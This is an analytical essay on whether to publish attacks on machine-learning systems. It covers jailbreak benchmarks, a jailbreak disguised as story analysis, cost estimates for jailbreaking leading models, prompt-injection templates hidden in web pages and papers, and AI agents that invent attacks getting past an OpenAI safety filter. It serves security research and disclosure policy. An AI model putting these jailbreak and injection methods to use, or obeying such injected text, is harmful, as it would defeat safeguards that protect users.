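Defenders can use published attacks to test their systems. Tramèr and colleagues report that almost nobody who proposed a defence in 2017 tested it against attacks designed to beat it. About a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Published attacks and guidelines probably account for much of this change. Even so, the same researchers broke all thirteen defences they examined, so better testing had not yet produced reliable ones. They suspected that earlier papers had taught readers too little by presenting only the finished attacks,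 so they also described how they had found each of their own.

Testers outside universities use published attacks too. The industry consortium MLCommons built *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) largely from existing methods. In July, F5 Labs (2026), part of a company that sells security products, added a newly published jailbreak to its test suite. The jailbreak disguises a forbidden question as a request to analyse a story.

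Such tests protect people only if developers can act on the results, and for jailbreaks they apparently can. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but could jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. A gap that large suggests that some developers use defences that others could copy, and publicity may push the others to copy them. This argument is weaker for altered images, which still fooled every leading company's models in 2026.

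Researchers can also supply a defence. Le Mercier and his colleagues built a detector that looks for the traces their phrases leave inside a model. On job applications it scored 99.3 percent on a measure that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms, and 91.6 percent when the phrases had an unfamiliar structure. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend putting extra effort into defensive tools, but point out that attackers can use a public detector too. After the Grover team removed the fake articles its own detector caught, the rest were harder to detect. A propagandist could filter articles the same way before posting them.

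### False confidence

Computer-security researchers mostly reject secrecy as a defence. Lent and colleagues give the usual reasons: secrets are hard to keep, they create a false sense of security, and they conflict with the openness that science needs. The thirty-odd broken defences are good evidence that secrecy creates a false sense of security. Without published attacks, people might still rely on those defences, just as some artists relied on Glaze.

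This is a strong argument for publishing the fact that a defence fails, but a weaker one for publishing the tool that defeats it. Users of an AI assistant need to know that a slightly altered picture can make it misidentify a medicine, and they can be careful without knowing how to alter the picture.

Supporters of full release reply, reasonably, that a company can dismiss a warning nobody can check. The MLCommons testers could not reproduce some published success rates, partly because researchers define a successful jailbreak differently. Without the original code, a tester whose attack fails can't tell whether the product has improved or he has built the attack wrongly. This shows that people who check attacks need the code, but not that everybody does.

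### Simple tricks and old methods

The criminals in one company's phishing logs used tricks such as blurred logos, which suggests that few of them got their methods from research papers. But methods from papers about ten years old still fooled commercial AI assistants in 2026.

Both findings can be true, because a published method may go unused until someone finds a way to profit from it. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that criminals start using a method on a large scale. If the maker fixes the flaw within three months, the chance that they start before the fix is about 0.5 percent. If the flaw stays open for ten years, the chance is about 18 percent. Rare use today is therefore less reassuring when nobody can fix the flaw. The phishing logs may also leave out the attacks that worked best.

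Lent and colleagues write that criminals are known to exploit published flaws, but they cite earlier work for this and don't describe a case. The evidence of copying is better for attacks that are only a sentence or two long. Khodayari and colleagues found that most of the instructions hidden in web pages came from a few dozen templates, and many of the requests for praise hidden in research papers were identical. The copiers may well have found the text on social media and not in research, but their copying shows that people will use attacks they would never devise themselves.

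Some people who cause harm with published attacks don't intend to. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers consider careless users as well as malicious ones, and mention a graduate student whose supposedly harmless computer worm spread much more aggressively than he expected. Ready-made code lets people use an attack without understanding it well enough to foresee who else it will affect. Releasing code with a paper therefore probably increases reckless use more than publishing the paper alone.

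Disclosure has also led to improvements in Gmail's attachment sorting, OpenAI's protection against model theft, and Glaze. Google and OpenAI knew about the attacks before the public did, so their cases support private reporting more than immediate publication. The prospect of publication may still have helped, since a company that expects a paper in 90 days has a deadline for fixing the problem.

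### AI that writes attacks

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues wrote that attacks tailored to a particular defence "cannot be automated". Five years later, two of the same researchers helped build a test of whether AI could automate such attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* gives an AI agent a defence's paper and code, and the agent must write a program that makes adversarial examples against that defence. The test includes 51 versions of real research defences and 24 simplified ones from a training course.

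In March 2025 the best agent broke 21 percent of the real defences. By July, when Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) published the final version, a combination of agents broke 37 percent of the real defences and 87 percent of the simplified ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30 percent of the real ones. No newer scores appear to be public, and models have improved so much since that 37 percent is a poor guide to what they could do in late 2026.

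*Claudini* (2026) gave an agent the more general task of inventing attack algorithms that work on many inputs. The agent started with 33 published methods and their scores, then repeatedly wrote and tested new ones on its own. These were white-box attacks on models with public parameters. The best new method got past an OpenAI safety filter on 32 of 40 dangerous test requests, compared with 19 for the best published method. Another new method succeeded every time against a Meta model trained to resist injected instructions, although the agent had developed it on unrelated models. The best earlier automated method succeeded 82 percent of the time.

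The agents depended heavily on published work. With the full library, Claude Opus 4.6 reduced its error score to 0.12, where zero means complete control of the target model's output. When it started with only one older method, it reached 2.12, even though it could search the web and found another published attack there. Most of the progress came from combining and adjusting known methods, and new ideas were rare. Each published attack can therefore contribute to stronger ones, including attacks its inventors never considered.

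In early 2025, by contrast, Carlini and colleagues found that giving their agents the paper that had already broken a defence did not significantly raise the success rate. The results may differ because the *Claudini* agents had working code and not just a paper, in which case withholding code would slow automated attackers too. Another possible explanation is that newer models make better use of what they read. If so, withholding code would not delay attackers for long, because an agent that can write new attacks can probably rebuild an old one from its description. In the example with 1,000 would-be attackers, the number who could build the attack from the paper would rise from 50 towards 400. More of them could also find the attack without the paper, so AI makes publication riskier but also makes secrecy less effective.

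Defenders can automate their work as well. *Claudini* proposes that every new defence should have to withstand attacks written by agents, and it releases all its attacks and code for this purpose. A company that keeps its model's parameters secret can run white-box tests that outsiders can't, an advantage it loses if it publishes them.

Automating attacks doesn't always make them much more effective. *APEX* (2026), which presents a defence for AI agents, reports that an automated attack tool did little better than the original attacks on one model. The paper limits this finding to that tool and model.

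### Outcomes and duties

People who agree about the likely effects of publication may still disagree about whether it is right. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary medical implant that adds ten years to a patient's life. Researchers find a flaw in its wireless connection. The maker has gone out of business, nobody can repair the flaw, and new patients are still receiving the implant. By assumption, no attacker will ever exploit the flaw, and publishing it would teach other researchers nothing. The researchers must either tell the public or tell nobody.

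If the decision is judged by its outcomes, the researchers should not publish. Some frightened patients would have the implant removed or refuse to get one, others would live in fear, and nobody would be safer. If 10,000 people had the implant and 1 percent gave it up because of the publication, those patients would lose a total of 1,000 years of life. But the researchers should publish if they are judged by their duties, because patients have a right to make informed decisions about their own bodies, even if most of them would prefer not to know.

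Kohno and colleagues don't say which answer is right, and they warn researchers not to pick whichever approach supports a decision they have already made. They also deliberately left out the uncertainty of real cases. If publication led to attacks, the outcomes would be worse, and someone reasoning from duties would have to consider the rights of the patients attacked.

Under both approaches, researchers in a simpler case should tell the maker before the public. The choice gets harder when the maker would ignore the flaw and sue to stop the paper. A private report would then leave users exposed and prevent anyone from warning them.

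Like the implant's flaw, the weakness exploited by the altered medicine photograph has no complete repair. But attacks are plausible here, and a warning inconveniences users very little because they can ask a pharmacist instead. Outcomes and duties therefore both favour telling the public about the weakness. Neither clearly requires the researchers to publish a program that makes such pictures, and a patient's right to know about a flaw does not include a right to the means of exploiting it.

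### Five forms of release

Researchers can choose how much to release, when, and to whom. The table compares five options, which they can also combine.

| Form of release | Whom it holds back | Main drawback | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Nobody | Unskilled people can run the attack | The thirteen attacks by Tramèr and colleagues |
| Method without code | People who can't build the attack themselves | Outsiders struggle to check the result | MLCommons, which keeps its attack code in internal records |
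| Delayed release | Everyone who can't rediscover it, for a while | Gains little if nobody can fix the flaw | OpenAI's larger GPT-2 models |
| Access on request | Anonymous attackers | Someone has to vet applicants, and copies may leak | Grover's larger model, for its first months |
| Private report | Everyone except the maker and independent discoverers | Users get no warning, and the maker may do nothing | A report to a company's security team |

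Delaying publication works only until someone else publishes. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version of GPT-2 to show that withholding the model was futile. They proved that skilled people could copy it, but not that a typical spammer could.

Teams that release everything give fairly similar reasons. Tramèr and colleagues wanted others to reproduce their results and re-examine the defences. The *AutoAdvExBench* team even put the agents' logs online, in *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*. Le Mercier and colleagues argue that secrecy would leave practitioners unaware of threats that determined attackers could discover for themselves. They ask people to use their code only for defensive research, which may influence an honest student but will not stop a criminal, and they released it under the MIT licence, which permits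 almost any use.

Academic standards also favour full release. Alotaibi and Ahmed used eight questions to judge a paper's quality, one of which was whether it released code or similar material. They also argue that defenders need to know about attacks that don't work well yet. That is a good reason to describe such attacks early, but a weaker one for releasing polished tools for them.

How much to publish depends on the flaw. If the maker can fix it, publishing the full method after the fix does little harm. If almost anyone could discover the attack, keeping it secret mostly hurts defenders. The hard cases are attacks that take skill to build and have no fix, like the altered pictures. For those, the most sensible compromise seems to be publishing the weakness and the evidence but giving the code only to vetted testers.

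The best argument against publishing a paper but giving its attack code only to vetted people is that this favours large companies. Their researchers could probably rediscover the attack, whereas a small firm or an independent critic may depend on public code to test a product. Unless vetting includes such people, the restriction will hurt the defenders who most need help. It will also fail if an AI agent can rebuild the code from the paper in an afternoon.

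### Proposals for shared norms

Most research teams decide alone what to publish, and a cautious team achieves little if another publishes the same code a month later. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020), written after two workshops with the Partnership on AI, proposes several shared rules. Expert panels could define an acceptable level of risk, and networks of colleagues could consider how a project might affect people in different social positions. Researchers would publish the results and social effects they expect before starting a project. Reviewers would apply stricter standards to riskier work, and conferences would keep a record of papers rejected as too dangerous.

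The institute also recommends that every conference require a statement of broader impact. This requirement is easy to introduce but probably does little by itself, since most of the NeurIPS statements that Albert and colleagues examined largely repeated the papers' conclusions. In the survey by Lent and colleagues, only 37 percent of papers on language-model security mentioned that someone might misuse the work. Stricter review of risky papers is more promising because a reviewer can insist on changes, such as removing code that works against a product with no fix. But researchers often post a paper and its code online before any reviewer sees them, and rejecting the paper later does not remove the code.
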